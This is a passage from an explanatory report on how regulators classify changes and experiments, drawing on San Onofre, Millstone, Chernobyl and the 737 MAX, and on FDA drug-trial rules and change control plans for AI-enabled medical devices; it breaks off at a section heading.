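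The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports that Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would replace the steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59. The new generators were as tall and as wide as the old ones, but each weighed 23.6 tons more, had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and used a new design for the bars that keep the tubes from vibrating. Edison's choice was normal. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced steam generators under the rule, and only 6 had done so after an amendment.

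Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, later complained that Edison had set out to avoid a license amendment by requiring its supplier to justify replacing the generators without prior approval. The NRC saw nothing wrong with this in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015 in response to the group's petition. NRC guidance allows a licensee to redesign a proposal so that it no longer needs approval. Edison did obtain amendments in 2009 for the related technical specifications, which covered tube inspection and repair and the peak containment pressure after an accident, but it obtained none for the design of the generators.

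Edison finished installing the generators in Unit 2 in April 2010 and those in Unit 3 in February 2011. On January 31, 2012, an alarm in Unit 3 showed that a tube was leaking. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), a follow-up inspection report, puts the leak at about 75 gallons a day. The licence allowed up to 150 gallons a day in steady operation, but the leak had grown quickly, so the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.0000452 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem.

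The leak was therefore trivial, but the wear in the generators was serious. Tubes had rubbed against each other and against their supports. Eight tubes in Unit 3 failed pressure tests, which meant they could have broken in some accidents. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, also had unexpected wear.

The flow of steam and water had made the tubes vibrate in a direction in which the bars did not hold them firmly enough. Mitsubishi had calculated that flow with a computer model called FIT-III, which gave velocities that were too low. When engineers used those velocities in the vibration analysis, the tubes appeared much further from instability than they were. The NRC (2013) found that the model's velocities had not been properly adjusted for generators with tubes in a triangular layout, and that there had been opportunities to notice the error during design.

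### The dispute over methods

The dispute over criterion (viii) was about a different set of programs, which calculated stresses. Edison's safety analysis described a program called ANSYS, but the analysis of the new generators used another, ABAQUS. Edison treated this as a change to one element of its method. It compared the programs on test cases, found that the results differed by less than 1 per cent and concluded that it did not need approval.

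The inspectors disagreed with Edison's reasoning. They thought Edison had switched to another method, so the benchmark was not enough and Edison needed to show that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for the purpose. Edison then produced several documents that described similar uses of the program, including research done for the NRC. The inspectors found that another plant's safety analysis described using it to study pipe ruptures. They decided that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this kind of work and that Edison had not needed an amendment. The NRC still recorded a minor violation of the record-keeping requirement because Edison's written evaluation had given the wrong reason.

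The inspectors also looked at how Edison had calculated the stresses in the tubes during a loss of coolant. For the old generators, analysts had used the program STRUDL to calculate how the structure would move, then ANSYS to calculate the stresses. For the new ones, Edison used ANSYS alone and combined a loss of coolant, an earthquake and a steam line break into a single worst case. The inspectors concluded that Edison had not changed its method, since ANSYS still calculated the stresses. This seems lenient, because a licensee can also depart from a method by changing one element of it, and Edison had left out a step. But Edison considered the combined case more severe than the old ones, and if it was right, the results may have been conservative anyway.

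The NRC Office of the Inspector General criticised the decision on ABAQUS because the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, and the inspectors had relied on approval for "similar" ones. The wording of the rule supports the inspector general. If approval for similar uses is enough, somebody must decide how similar the uses have to be, and at San Onofre NRC staff made that decision after the generators had failed.

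The inspector general also examined an NRC inspection from 2009, when Edison was starting to install the generators in Unit 2. The inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation as one of 35 sampled items and found no problem. NRC experts who read the same documents after the shutdown found conclusions with too little support and changes of method that the screening had not listed. The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance" that the NRC was right in 2009 to accept that Edison did not need an amendment.

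NRC officials gave the inspector general different answers about whether Edison had needed a license amendment. The leader of the inspection after the leak thought it had not, but said his team's sampling might have missed something. The acting head of the office that regulates reactors could not say whether Edison had needed one. A former deputy administrator of the NRC region responsible for San Onofre said that, in hindsight, Edison should have applied for an amendment and the NRC would not have approved the design.

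In its 2015 decision, the NRC formally found that Edison had complied with 10 CFR 50.59 when it concluded that it did not need an amendment. The decision quotes a staff review that attributed the failure to an unrecognised design error, on which the rule and Edison's evaluation "did not have any bearing". Licensees must verify a design under separate requirements before they begin an evaluation. The NRC had cited Edison for violating those requirements and rated the finding for Unit 3 as having low to moderate safety significance.

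Nobody knows whether an amendment review would have found the fault. The former deputy administrator knew how the agency worked, but he gave his opinion after the tubes had failed. Reviewers would have received calculations showing ample margin against vibration, and Mitsubishi and Edison had both missed the error in the model that produced them. A reviewer might have asked whether anyone had tested the model on a triangular layout, but the review might equally have focused on stresses, as the later dispute over methods did.

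Criterion (viii) offers limited protection against this kind of error, because a benchmark compares one calculation with another, and two programs can agree to within 1 per cent while both are wrong about the plant. Engineers noticed the low velocities when they compared FIT-III with ATHOS, another flow model, which they had developed after the leak.

Edison tried for more than a year to restart Unit 2. On June 7, 2013, it announced that it would close both reactors permanently, nine years before their licences were due to expire. Its letter to the NRC did not give a reason. Friends of the Earth had asked the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment and to suspend its licences until it did, and the agency declared these requests moot because the reactors could no longer run.

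### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to relax its control of methods, as part of a wider revision of its rules under an executive order of May 2025. It argues that many safety analyses rely on methods from decades ago, while newer models can give more realistic results. Under the present rule, a licensee that wants to use a newer model may have to apply for a license amendment because the model departs from the old method, even if it is better. The NRC believes this discourages licensees from adopting better tools and wastes both their effort and its own.

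The argument is plausible, since a realistic model will often give results further from the limit than a pessimistic one, and a change of method that has this effect requires approval. But licensees can already adopt a method that the NRC has approved for the same use without new approval, or modify their existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

Under the proposal, a licensee could set up a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far the results could be wrong. The licensee could adopt a new method without further approval if the NRC had approved the programme for that method and the method met the programme's credibility criteria. The NRC rejected a single generic programme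 because reactors and methods differ too much. It points to the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on credibility assessments and to a similar standard that the aviation industry is developing.

The NRC would then mostly review how licensees select and apply methods, rather than the methods themselves. In its own description, this would replace a method's "inherent conservatisms" as the basis for licensing. Those conservatisms are one of the two margins the commission set out to protect in 1999. In the containment example, a licensee with an approved programme could adopt the method that gives 47 and then install equipment that takes the figure to 56, without applying for approval of either. If the programme is sound, this removes only conservatism the plant did not need, but the licensee will also judge later changes by any bad model the programme lets through.

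San Onofre can support either side. FIT-III needed to be validated for its intended use, and criterion (viii) does not require that validation when results are conservative or essentially the same. But Edison and Mitsubishi already had a duty to verify the design, and Mitsubishi traced the vibration to gaps in its own programme requirements. A regulator that approves programmes must be able to tell from the documents whether a programme would catch such a mistake.

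The other proposed amendment would let licensees use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. The commission had declined to use such numbers in 1999. In the transcript of the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), an NRC executive attributes the earlier restrictions to immature methods of risk assessment and simulation, which he says have since improved a great deal. This improvement answers the old objection to risk figures more fully than the objection to uncontrolled methods, which was mainly that licensees would be judging their plants by a standard they had changed themselves.

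In its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026), a body of experts that advises the commission, lists the thresholds. A change must add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the estimated frequency of core damage, or one event in two million years of reactor operation. The plant's total must stay below 10⁻⁴ a year, or one event in ten thousand years. For a large early release of radioactive material, both figures are ten times lower. It would take 200 changes of the maximum size to add 10⁻⁴, so the limit on the total is distant, but the estimates give a running total, unlike verbal judgements that a change is "minimal". The licensee must also maintain its safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

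The committee broadly supported the rulemaking but had reservations about both amendments. It found little guidance on how licensees should decide whether margins and defence in depth are still adequate. NRC staff now check those judgements when they review applications that rely on risk results, but under the proposal the licensee could approve its own change. The committee recommended that early audits and inspections focus on these self-approvals. The 2009 inspection at San Onofre suggests that such audits would need to examine more than a sample of documents.

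The NRC expects the amendment on methods to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, because their operators could improve their models as data came in without repeated reviews. But its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the programmes would attract established suppliers, because they have long operating experience and plenty of test data, and that developers of advanced reactors might struggle without either. The committee's doubt is well founded, because validation needs measurements, and a new design has few when its models are most likely to be wrong.

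The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 16, 2026, and the public could comment until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). On July 1, NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was aiming for the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

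## Who classifies a change, and what has happened when the classification was wrong?

Under 10 CFR 50.59, licensees classify their own proposals. The engineers who want to install a new pump, or their colleagues, decide whether it counts as a change, whether screening is enough and whether it meets any of the eight criteria. If they decide it needs no approval, they install it, and the NRC may hear about it up to two years later or not at all.

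An operator can misclassify a change because the rule is bad, because someone misapplies a good rule, or because nobody yet knows the relevant fact. Each cause needs a different remedy, and accidents often involve more than one.

### Records, reports and samples

Before screening a proposal, a licensee decides whether the rule applies to it. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for inspectors, suggests distinguishing maintenance from a change by asking whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. Temporary alterations that support maintenance are also exempt, unless the licensee expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power. The guide warns against screening a proposal just by searching the safety analysis for the name of a component, because a change to one part can affect another through heat or physical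 contact. At most plants, an on-site group must also review modifications that affect safety.

The licensee keeps its written reasons for deciding that a proposal needs no approval. It must report to the NRC at least every two years, but the report contains only a brief description of each change, test or experiment and a summary of its evaluation. Federal regulations require licensees to keep records of changes to the facility until the operating licence ends, but records of tests and experiments for only five years.

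The NRC Office of the Inspector General quotes rates of 475 first checks and 5 evaluations per reactor each year. At those rates, about 99 out of 100 classifications never appear in the report sent to the NRC, which sees them only if an inspector asks.

Inspectors look at a small sample. For a site with one reactor, NRC (2006) required them to review at least 5 evaluations and 10 decisions that no evaluation was needed. By 2016 the NRC required at least 18 items of any of these kinds and expected the work to take 86 to 106 hours. It did this inspection every three years. A single reactor would have produced about 1,425 first checks in that time, so inspectors could meet the minimum by reading roughly one in 80. The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) made these reviews part of a broader inspection held every four years, and a newer NRC procedure combines them with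 several other engineering inspections.

Finding no errors at one site is weak evidence that the licensee classifies changes correctly. If inspectors picked 18 items at random and found all of them correctly classified, the licensee could still be misclassifying up to 15 per cent of its proposals, at 95 per cent confidence. Inspectors get stronger evidence if they pick the items most likely to matter, and pooling results from many sites would narrow the range considerably. But the number of problems they find also depends on the inspection procedure. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) noted fewer findings in 2017 and attributed the drop to a revised procedure rather than to better work by licensees.

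### The turbine test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine ran a test that ended with the destruction of the reactor. They wanted to confirm that if the plant lost its power supply in an accident, the turbine would generate enough electricity as it slowed down to keep cooling water moving. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of this safety feature. A test on Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine's power faded too soon, and the plant tried again in 1984 and 1985 with modified equipment.

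*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, corrects the 1986 account by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group. It reprints two Soviet reports, and both say it was wrong to regard the test as purely electrical. The test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protection systems, and its programme required operators to disconnect the emergency core cooling system. One report, by a commission for the Soviet nuclear regulator, says the plant should have classed the test as a complex test of the whole unit, needing approval from the reactor's designers, its scientific manager and the regulator.

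According to the same commission, the national regulations then in force let plant managers run such a test without asking any of those bodies. The approval that the IAEA describes came from the plant's chief engineer, who authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling, as local procedures allowed.

According to the other Soviet report, the plant's own operating procedures required the managers to get approval from the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety for any change that had implications for nuclear safety. The report's working group included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor's design and physics, who had an interest in drawing attention to the plant's failings, but the report cites a specific document for this requirement. The two accounts are compatible. The managers broke no national rule by approving the test themselves, but they may well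 have broken the plant's procedures. The requirement would not have seemed relevant to someone who thought of the test as electrical work.

The test then departed from the programme the plant had approved. It was meant to start at a thermal power of 700 megawatts. The electricity grid controller asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. Shortly after midnight the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, and decided to run the test at that level. In the IAEA's words, they "did not stop and think", and nobody classified the short-notice change to the test conditions.

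For the first 36 seconds, the test went as expected. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. The control rods should have stopped the reaction, but they had graphite sections at their lower ends. As the rods came down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there. The extra heat made more steam, which in this type of reactor sped up the reaction further. Within about ten seconds, the pressure was bursting the fuel channels.

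In 1986 the IAEA's group accepted a Soviet account that mainly blamed the operators, but by 1992 the group put more emphasis on the reactor's design. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and announced limits on how many rods they could fully withdraw, but nobody imposed the limits. The staff at Chernobyl knew of a minimum number of rods to keep in the core, and they violated it. They believed the minimum was there to help them balance power across the reactor, and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

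The commission also described how the reactor could have reached nearly the same state without any test. If its automatic systems had cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts during normal operation, a shutdown about an hour later could have had the same result. How the plant classified the test therefore seems to matter less than the reactor's design. A correct classification might have prevented the accident that night, but it would have left the same fault in every reactor of the type.

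The IAEA's group was more optimistic about review. It thought independent analysis would "surely" have revealed the design faults, and that requiring independent approval of changes would have gone a long way towards preventing the accident. But the Soviet authorities had already approved a design that violated their own safety standards, and the group described the regulator as neither independent nor effective. A better argument for outside review in this case is that if the plant had sent its programme to the designers, people who knew about the rods would have seen it, though they had not acted on that knowledge before.

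In the Chernobyl case, the national rule was bad because it let a plant approve such a test alone. The staff also broke existing rules. The operators in the control room did not know the most important fact, which the designers had known for three years.

### Refuelling at Millstone

After Chernobyl, the NRC examined whether American plants could also run tests without proper review. In *Task CH1*, written in 1989, NRC staff said that licensees successfully carried out thousands of reviews under 10 CFR 50.59 each year. They also said that some reviews had been inadequate, though not how many, and that the NRC had therefore not reviewed some tests and changes that it should have. The industry was already preparing guidance, which it published in 1989. NRC staff considered the guidance generally sound but would not endorse it, because parts of it conflicted with the wording of the rule.

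In 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a nuclear plant in Connecticut, had been working outside its safety analysis during routine refuelling. During refuelling, operators move used fuel into a pool of water, which has to carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The safety analysis treated moving about a third of the fuel as normal and moving all of it as exceptional. The plant routinely moved all of it, which put more heat into the pool than the normal case allowed for. George Galatis, an engineer at the company that owned the plant, spent years objecting, as Eric Pooley reported in *Nuclear Warriors*, a 1996 *Time* cover story.

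No accident resulted, and late in 1995 the NRC amended the licence to allow the practice. It may therefore have been acceptable all along under suitable conditions, but the company had not asked for permission. The staff had the facts they needed, since the physics was well known and they could see how much fuel they were moving, but somebody had to compare a familiar job with a document. Repetition probably made that less likely, because a procedure that a plant follows at every refuelling hardly looks like a change.

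The discovery led the NRC's chairman to question the whole arrangement that lets licensees make changes without approval, and her staff began a review. In 1997 the staff reported that they had concerns about only a small share of the situations that licensees evaluate, and that evaluations had improved since the industry issued its guidance. They said problems arose mostly where the rule's wording was unclear and they and the licensees had interpreted it differently.

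They also found a weakness in the safety analysis against which licensees compare proposed changes. Licensees had to update it periodically, but neither they nor the NRC had made sure that the updates included all new analyses. If a plant had added equipment to meet a later requirement, the safety analysis might not mention it, and the rule might then not cover further changes to that equipment. Some licensees also wanted to delete material they considered unimportant. The staff held that they could do so only as a direct result of a change to the plant or its procedures, because each deletion could also remove something from the rule's coverage.

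The staff also addressed departures that already existed. A licensee that finds a worn or wrongly installed part has not proposed a change, so the staff did not require an evaluation if the licensee fixed the problem promptly. But if the licensee passed up the first suitable opportunity to fix it, the staff would treat the delay as a change. If the condition turned out to need approval, the plant could usually keep running, provided the necessary equipment still worked and the licensee applied within days. After a shutdown, the plant could not restart until the licensee had fixed the problem or received approval.

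Millstone was therefore mainly a case of people failing to apply a rule, though the rule relied on a document that nobody had kept complete. The staff's review, which began with Millstone's failure to ask for approval, contributed to the 1999 revision of the rule, under which plants have to ask less often.

### The 737 MAX

An assessment can become outdated before a product is approved, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

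In its first version, MCAS operated only at high speed. To activate, it needed readings of both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the plane's acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration reading. After these changes, a single faulty sensor could activate it, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down in this way before crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

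Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after it expanded the function. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator but had not simulated a faulty sensor. In the crashes, the pilots had to deal with the alarms that the faulty sensor set off as well as the movement of the nose.

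Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS, according to *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they had agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

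Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look like a minor addition. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes notes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function. They worried that a new function could mean more certification work and training. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The committee was investigating Boeing and the FAA under intense public pressure, but on this point it relied on Boeing's own documents.

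Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS in about four seconds. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The rules were also partly at fault. In 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA's process for modified aircraft focused on the parts that had changed and did not adequately cover how they affected the aircraft as a whole. But Boeing could have sent the FAA's engineers an updated description of MCAS without any new rule.

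The comparison with 10 CFR 50.59 is imperfect because Boeing expanded MCAS before the FAA had certified the aircraft. A nuclear licensee compares its proposals with an analysis the regulator has already accepted. Boeing was still preparing its analysis, and different parts of the FAA were working from different versions.

### Changes that leave no case to study

These cases are well documented because something went wrong or someone complained, whereas a correct classification leaves only a form in a file. In 2002 the NRC counted 104 operating power reactors that had to keep records under the rule. At the rates estimated in 2015, licensees with that many reactors would make about 49,000 first checks and 520 full evaluations a year. A few famous failures are not enough to estimate how often licensees are wrong, or to conclude that operators usually misjudge their own changes.

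Accident reports leave out other errors too. If a licensee wrongly approves its own change and nothing fails, the change looks like a correctly approved one until an inspector reads the file. Accident reports also don't cover harmless changes that licensees needlessly sent to the regulator, or improvements they abandoned to avoid an application.

Accident investigators know how the event ended, and they may depend on interested parties to tell them what the rules were. In 1986 the IAEA group blamed operators at Chernobyl for breaking a safety rule against continuous operation below 700 megawatts. Soviet experts had told the group that this rule existed, but it did not. The group also blamed the operators for breaking the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling, but it later learned that the chief engineer could authorise this.

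A better estimate would come from having engineers who did not know the outcome reclassify a random sample of past changes, including those that never got beyond screening. The NRC's inspections come closest to this, but inspectors select their samples by judgement. They can also miss what the licensee missed, as they did when they reviewed the San Onofre steam generators in 2009.

### Asking about everything

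An operator that calls a change routine avoids an application, a delay and possibly a public hearing. It can do this without lying, either by describing the change narrowly, as Boeing did with MCAS, or by redesigning it to stay below the threshold, which the NRC permits and which developers could also do under AI laws. The 2001 inspectors' guide rules out some of the easier methods, such as pairing a harmful change with an unrelated helpful one, or offsetting a higher likelihood of failure with a lower radiation dose.

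The regulator could instead review every change. The work required would depend on how closely it looked. The 2016 inspection allowed roughly five hours for each item in the minimum sample. At that rate, reviewing 49,000 first checks a year would take about 245,000 hours, or the full-time work of around 120 people. That would be expensive but possible. A full licence amendment takes far more work, though, and even a replacement bolt would have to wait for review.

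A quick review of every change would probably catch cases like Millstone, where a reader only had to compare a practice with the safety analysis. It would be much less likely to catch an error in a supplier's calculations or a hazard missing from the application. Finding those requires fewer, deeper reviews by people who can question the designers and do not answer to them. It therefore seems better to leave most classification with operators but check more of the changes they screen out, especially when they have something to gain from a particular classification.

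Extra review can also discourage tests that would make a plant safer. In its work after Chernobyl, the NRC noted that tests carry a risk of human error, and that this risk had not always been weighed against the risk of testing less often or not at all. The turbine test at Chernobyl was an attempt to find out whether a safety feature worked, more than two years after the plant began relying on it.

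## How do drug and device regulators separate ordinary use, planned change and experiment?

The nuclear rule treats an activity as ordinary unless it takes the plant outside its safety analysis, but American drug law treats the use of a drug as an experiment by default. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the federal rules on testing medicines in people, defines an experiment as "any use of a drug" except the use of a marketed drug "in the course of medical practice".

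Before experimenting on people, the sponsor (the company, university or doctor behind the study) must normally send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. The IND describes the planned study and earlier findings about the drug. The sponsor does not need the FDA's approval, but the FDA reviews the plan and can impose a clinical hold, an order not to begin or continue the study.

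### What counts as an experiment with a drug

The definition covers much more than trials of new medicines. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs)* (2013), a guide for researchers, includes studies in which researchers give people histamine, a substance the body makes itself, to provoke a reaction, or infect them with a bacterium to see how a disease develops. The histamine and the bacterium count as drugs because the researchers intend them to affect the body, even though they aren't trying to treat the participants.

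The FDA also treats trials of approved medicines for their approved purposes as experiments. A draft of its rules had left this unclear. After a commenter asked about it, the agency widened the wording in the final version, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), to cover any drug used in a clinical study. It argued that every study carries a risk that the patients' interests will come second to the study's.

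Researchers have sometimes assumed that they can study a familiar substance without an investigational new drug (IND) application. After a death in research at Johns Hopkins University, FDA official Robert Temple stressed that the exemption for marketed drugs covers only the version on the market, according to *FDA says off-the-shelf should be on the record*. *When Does Innovative Care Become Clinical Research*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that in March 2003 the FDA sent a warning letter to an asthma specialist at Johns Hopkins for running a clinical investigation without an IND, and cited the definition of an experiment.

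### Why off-label prescribing escapes

A drug's labelling is the official description of what it is for, who should take it and how much. Doctors may prescribe a marketed drug for other purposes (off-label use), and the IND rules do not apply when they do so to treat a patient.

Suppose two doctors give the same dose of a blood-pressure drug for anxiety, a use the labelling does not mention. One is treating patients. The other assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo and compares the results. Only the second is conducting an experiment, although the drug carries the same risks in both cases.

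One commenter in the 1980s objected that this deprived the FDA of control over off-label use and the public of useful information about it. The FDA replied that Congress had not meant it to regulate the practice of medicine, which was left mainly to state licensing laws and product liability law. It said it learned about off-label use from doctors' reports of side effects, manufacturers' monitoring and published studies. This explains who is responsible for off-label prescribing, but not whether such prescribing is any better understood than a trial. A doctor who treats a hundred patients off-label and publishes nothing adds very little to what anyone knows, yet faces fewer rules than one who sets out to learn whether the treatment works. However, a doctor in ordinary practice can change the treatment as soon as it stops suiting the patient, which a trial's protocol may not allow.

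### When a study of a marketed drug is exempt

A study of a drug that is lawfully on the US market can be an experiment and still need no IND. It must meet all of these conditions:

- The sponsor does not intend the results to support a new approved use or any other significant change to the labelling.
- If it is a prescription drug, the sponsor does not intend the results to support a significant change in its advertising.
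- The study does not involve a dose, route into the body, group of patients or other factor that significantly increases the drug's risks or makes them less acceptable.
- An ethics board reviews the study, and participants give informed consent.
- Nobody uses the study to promote or commercialise the drug.

The condition on risk is the closest to the nuclear criteria, but it also covers what patients stand to gain. The FDA's first draft mentioned only increases in risk. A commenter pointed out that a high dose approved for a very serious illness might be wrong for a study of a milder one. The side effects could be equally common and severe in both groups, but people who are less ill have less reason to accept them. The FDA agreed that this was a defect and added wording on the acceptability of the risks. The nuclear rule compares doses and likelihoods but leaves out any benefit from the change.

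The FDA gave examples of how to apply the condition. Putting a drug in a capsule instead of a tablet rarely matters, but the agency presumes that a switch to intravenous use significantly increases the risk. A lower dose can also be more dangerous. If researchers give too little of an antiviral drug, the virus may become resistant, and a proper dose may then fail.

Researchers usually decide for themselves whether a study is exempt. Some commenters objected that the word "significantly" was too vague. They expected conscientious researchers to keep asking the FDA for advice, or to be so afraid of breaking the rule that the exemption would be useless. The FDA answered that judging the risk of a treatment is an everyday part of medicine. Nuclear licensees also classify their own proposals, but most of their screenings stay in their files, while an ethics board reviews every exempt study before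 it starts.

Because of the condition on labelling, whether a trial needs an IND can depend more on who sponsors it than on its risk. If a manufacturer runs a well-controlled trial of its own drug for a new use, the FDA infers that it wants to change the labelling, so the trial needs an IND. A university could generally run a similar trial without one, because it has no power to change the label. The FDA treats the two differently because it wants to check the design of studies whose results it will later have to rely on, rather than because the participants' safety differs.

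### Changing a medical device

For experiments with medical devices, the threshold depends mainly on potential harm. Under 21 CFR Part 812, a study needs FDA approval before it starts if the device poses a "significant risk", meaning a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The rule lists implants, devices that support life and devices that are important in diagnosis or treatment, but the test for these and any other device is whether it has that potential. If the risk is not significant, an ethics board can approve the study without an application to the FDA. The sponsor assesses the risk first, the ethics board can disagree, and the FDA has the final say. The British nuclear categories are similar, since they depend on how much harm could result if the work is done badly.

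A different rule applies to changes once a device is on the market. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is a fuller review. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement unless an exception applies. The manufacturer documents smaller changes in its own records.

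"Could" is close to the "may be increased" that the NRC dropped from the nuclear rule in 1999. "Significantly" makes the device rule more lenient. But "affect" includes improvements, so on its face the rule also covers a change that makes a device much better, whereas the nuclear criteria mostly concern changes for the worse. A manufacturer that redesigns a hip implant once in ten years can tolerate this, but one whose software improves whenever it learns from more data would have to keep applying.

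### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave device manufacturers another option. They can include a predetermined change control plan in a device application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, they may later make the listed changes without a new submission. The law covers all kinds of devices. The FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices on December 4, 2024 and reissued it on August 18, 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional and contain only changes that would otherwise need a submission.

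Suppose a company sells software that examines brain scans and alerts a specialist if a large artery seems to be blocked, which can mean a stroke. The software detects 87 per cent of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 89 per cent of scans without one (its specificity). These are the figures for ContaCT, a real product used as an example in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). In our invented plan, the company wants to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, some of which use a make of scanner missing from the original data.

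The plan has three parts. In the first, the description of modifications, the company specifies the retraining, the new scanner and the performance it expects. It also states whether staff or software will make the update, when hospitals will receive it and what they will have to do.

In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will carry out and check the change. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, lists four elements that the FDA expects here:

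- **Data management.** The company will test the software on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.
- **Retraining.** It will retrain once it has collected 5,000 new scans.
- **Performance evaluation.** It will release the new version only if sensitivity is at least 87 per cent and specificity at least 89 per cent. These are its acceptance criteria, fixed before anyone has seen the results.
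- **Update procedures.** It will tell hospitals about the new version, revise the labelling and monitor the software in use.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device as modified by each change with the unmodified device, considers whether the software might work less well for some patients, and explains how its tests would reveal this. It also has to describe how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

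Now suppose the retrained software detects 91 per cent of blockages but clears only 86 per cent of healthy scans. Among 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a blockage, it would miss 9 blockages instead of 13 and raise 126 false alarms instead of 99. Because the new version has failed a criterion, the company must record the failure and may not release that version under the plan, even though some doctors would accept 27 more false alarms to catch four more blockages.

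According to Baumhardt, however, only an "unresolvable" failure rules out the change. If the company finds that a hospital mislabelled some of the test scans, for example, it may correct the labels and test again. Retesting in such cases is sensible, but the company has an interest in finding such an explanation. If a version that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

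The company also cannot simply lower the specificity criterion to 85 per cent or choose an easier test. If it does not follow the methods and specifications in the protocol, even a listed change falls outside the plan and probably needs a new submission. A company that releases such a change without one risks having its device seized. It can apply to amend the plan, but the FDA generally reviews amendments as part of a new submission for the device. The NRC similarly controls methods of evaluation.

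### What a plan cannot contain

Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, so the company could not use its plan to make the stroke software look for brain tumours. The changes should generally also keep the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* points out that the guidance allows "certain modifications" to the indications but does not explain which ones.

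The FDA also recommends that a plan include a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A promise to "improve the model as new techniques appear" would not qualify, because nobody could write an acceptance criterion for it. Software may make some of the changes automatically as it learns, but the manufacturer must still describe them in advance. The agency judges each plan individually and may refuse a change for one device that it would accept for another.

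### Many acceptable updates

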